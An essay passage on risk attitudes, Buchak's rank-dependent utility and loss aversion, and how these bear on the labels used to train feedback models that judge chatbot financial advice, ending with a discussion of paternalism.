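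The philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends unequal weighting as rational. In Buchak's theory, people can differ in how much importance they give to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, even if they agree about the probabilities and value the outcomes equally. For a gamble with a chance p of the better of two outcomes,

value = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)].

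Here u is the utility of an outcome and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. Expected utility theory is the special case r(p) = p. If the better outcome has a 50 percent chance, someone with r(p) = p² gives it a weight of 0.25. They still believe the chance is 50 percent, but they care more about how badly things could go.

This allows choices that expected utility theory forbids. Many people prefer a sure 500,000 dollars to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of 500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of 2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of 500,000. Under expected utility theory, no utility function can produce both preferences. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that nothing, 500,000 dollars and 2.5 million dollars have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Extended to three outcomes, Buchak's formula then gives the sure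 sum a value of 1 and the first gamble 0.99. It gives the 10 percent chance of 2.5 million a value of 0.020 and the 11 percent chance of 500,000 a value of 0.012, so both popular choices are rational.

When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw the problem, he made this pair of choices, which his own axioms rule out. After rewriting the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he decided that his second choice was an error. Infante and colleagues accept that Savage could settle the conflict this way, but see no reason why everyone who reflects on it should agree with him.

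Buchak's defence covers probability weighting but not loss aversion, which, as Thoma notes, theories of this kind leave out. It also does not excuse false beliefs. Suppose a user has a 1 percent chance of losing 10,000 dollars and could insure against it for 150 dollars. The expected loss is only 100 dollars, but a user who weighted probabilities by the 1992 formula and valued losses in proportion to their size would pay up to about 400. A feedback model should mark down a reply that puts the risk at 4 percent, because that is false. That objection does not apply to a reply that gives the correct risk, explains that the insurance costs 50 dollars more than the expected loss, and adds that the security may be worth it.

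### Advising a loss-averse saver

Suppose a user has 1,000 dollars to invest for a year and asks a chatbot what to do with it. A savings account would gain 40 dollars for certain. A fund has an even chance of gaining 200 dollars or losing 60, an average gain of 70. Without curvature or probability weighting, the fund is worth 100 − 30λ to the user, so the user should prefer it if λ is below 2. The table compares what suits three users with what two feedback models would favour if they applied their own λ to everyone.

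| User's λ | Value of the fund to the user | Better for the user | Favoured by a model with λ = 1 | Favoured by a model with λ = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76 | Fund | Fund | Account |
| 1.5 | 55 | Fund | Fund | Account |
| 2.25 | 32.5 | Account | Fund | Account |

The loss-averse feedback model favours the wrong advice for two of the three users, and following it would cost each of them an average of 30 dollars a year. The feedback model with no loss aversion favours the wrong advice for the third. A λ of 1 is also an attitude to losses, so removing a feedback model's loss aversion does not make it neutral between users. Setting λ to the human average would not help either, because at the meta-analytic mean of 1.955 the fund is worth about 41 dollars and the feedback model would narrowly favour it for everyone.

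The labels should instead depend on the user's attitude. If the user writes that they would hate to see the balance fall, the feedback model should give more credit to a reply that recommends the account. The reward model can learn this distinction because its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. A developer could test the labels by changing only the user's stated attitude and checking whether the verdict changes. If the feedback model favours the account whatever the user writes, its labels reflect its own preference rather than the user's, and optimisation can turn even a slight preference of this kind into nearly uniform advice.

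Good advice can still question the saver's attitude. Suppose a saver with λ = 2.25 faces the same choice every year for ten years, always with 1,000 dollars invested, and good and bad years are independent. Judged one year at a time, the account is always worth more to the saver, at 40 against 32.5 for the fund. Over the whole period, the fund gains 700 dollars on average and the account 400. The fund has only a 5.5 percent chance of losing money overall, and if the saver applies the same λ to the ten-year total, the fund is worth about 691 to them, compared with 400 for the account. The two calculations differ only in the period over which the saver counts a loss.

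A reply could show the saver both calculations and ask which result matters to them. A saver who would lose sleep after every bad year has a reason to keep the account, while one who cares only about the final total has been choosing badly by their own standards. A feedback model should rate this reply above one that decides for the saver, provided the figures are correct and the saver has not already said which result matters.

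### The risk of paternalism

Horter and colleagues admit that they "run the risk of paternalism" when they let a language model overrule people's explicit preferences. In their defence, they say they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. They also argue that biases help people decide quickly, so developers should not unthinkingly pass them on to a language model, especially when users may accept its answers with little questioning.

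The appeal to psychology works well for errors of logic. In a famous problem, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For loss aversion, psychologists have shown that people depart from expected value, but not that they are wrong to do so. The dispute over Oprea's experiment has not settled whether they are. The argument about quick decisions has a similar limit. A language model may not need the shortcuts that save people effort, but the argument doesn't cover a user's distress at losing money, which is not a shortcut.

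The paternalism objection also depends on whose choices are overridden. An annotator who compares two pieces of financial advice is usually judging what a stranger should do. Correcting for the annotator's loss aversion does not interfere with the annotator's own savings, and leaving it in the labels may impose it on users who do not share it. The objection applies when the correction leads the trained model to disregard what its users want. It is more serious if the model invests the money itself, because a user can ignore bad advice but may not be able to undo a bad investment.

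Thoma lists several reasons why economists usually defer to people's own judgment. People tend to know their interests better than officials do, and authorities should not impose one idea of a good life. Overruling someone for their own good can also be insulting. Correcting only how people pursue their goals is meant to avoid these objections, but it requires knowing the goals. A developer who sees two replies and a short prompt usually knows much less about the user than a doctor knows about a patient.

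Infante and colleagues propose a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor may adjust a patient's inconsistent answers to fit a workable model of decisions without claiming to have discovered what the patient truly wanted. In a later paper, Sugden recommends this approach because decision-makers then state their value judgments openly instead of presenting them as facts about people's true preferences. A developer could state such a judgment in the constitution, for example as a principle that replies should give the possible gains and losses and ask about the user's attitude when it would change the advice. Outsiders could then read the rule and object to it, which is much harder when the judgment is hidden in the weights given to individual labels.
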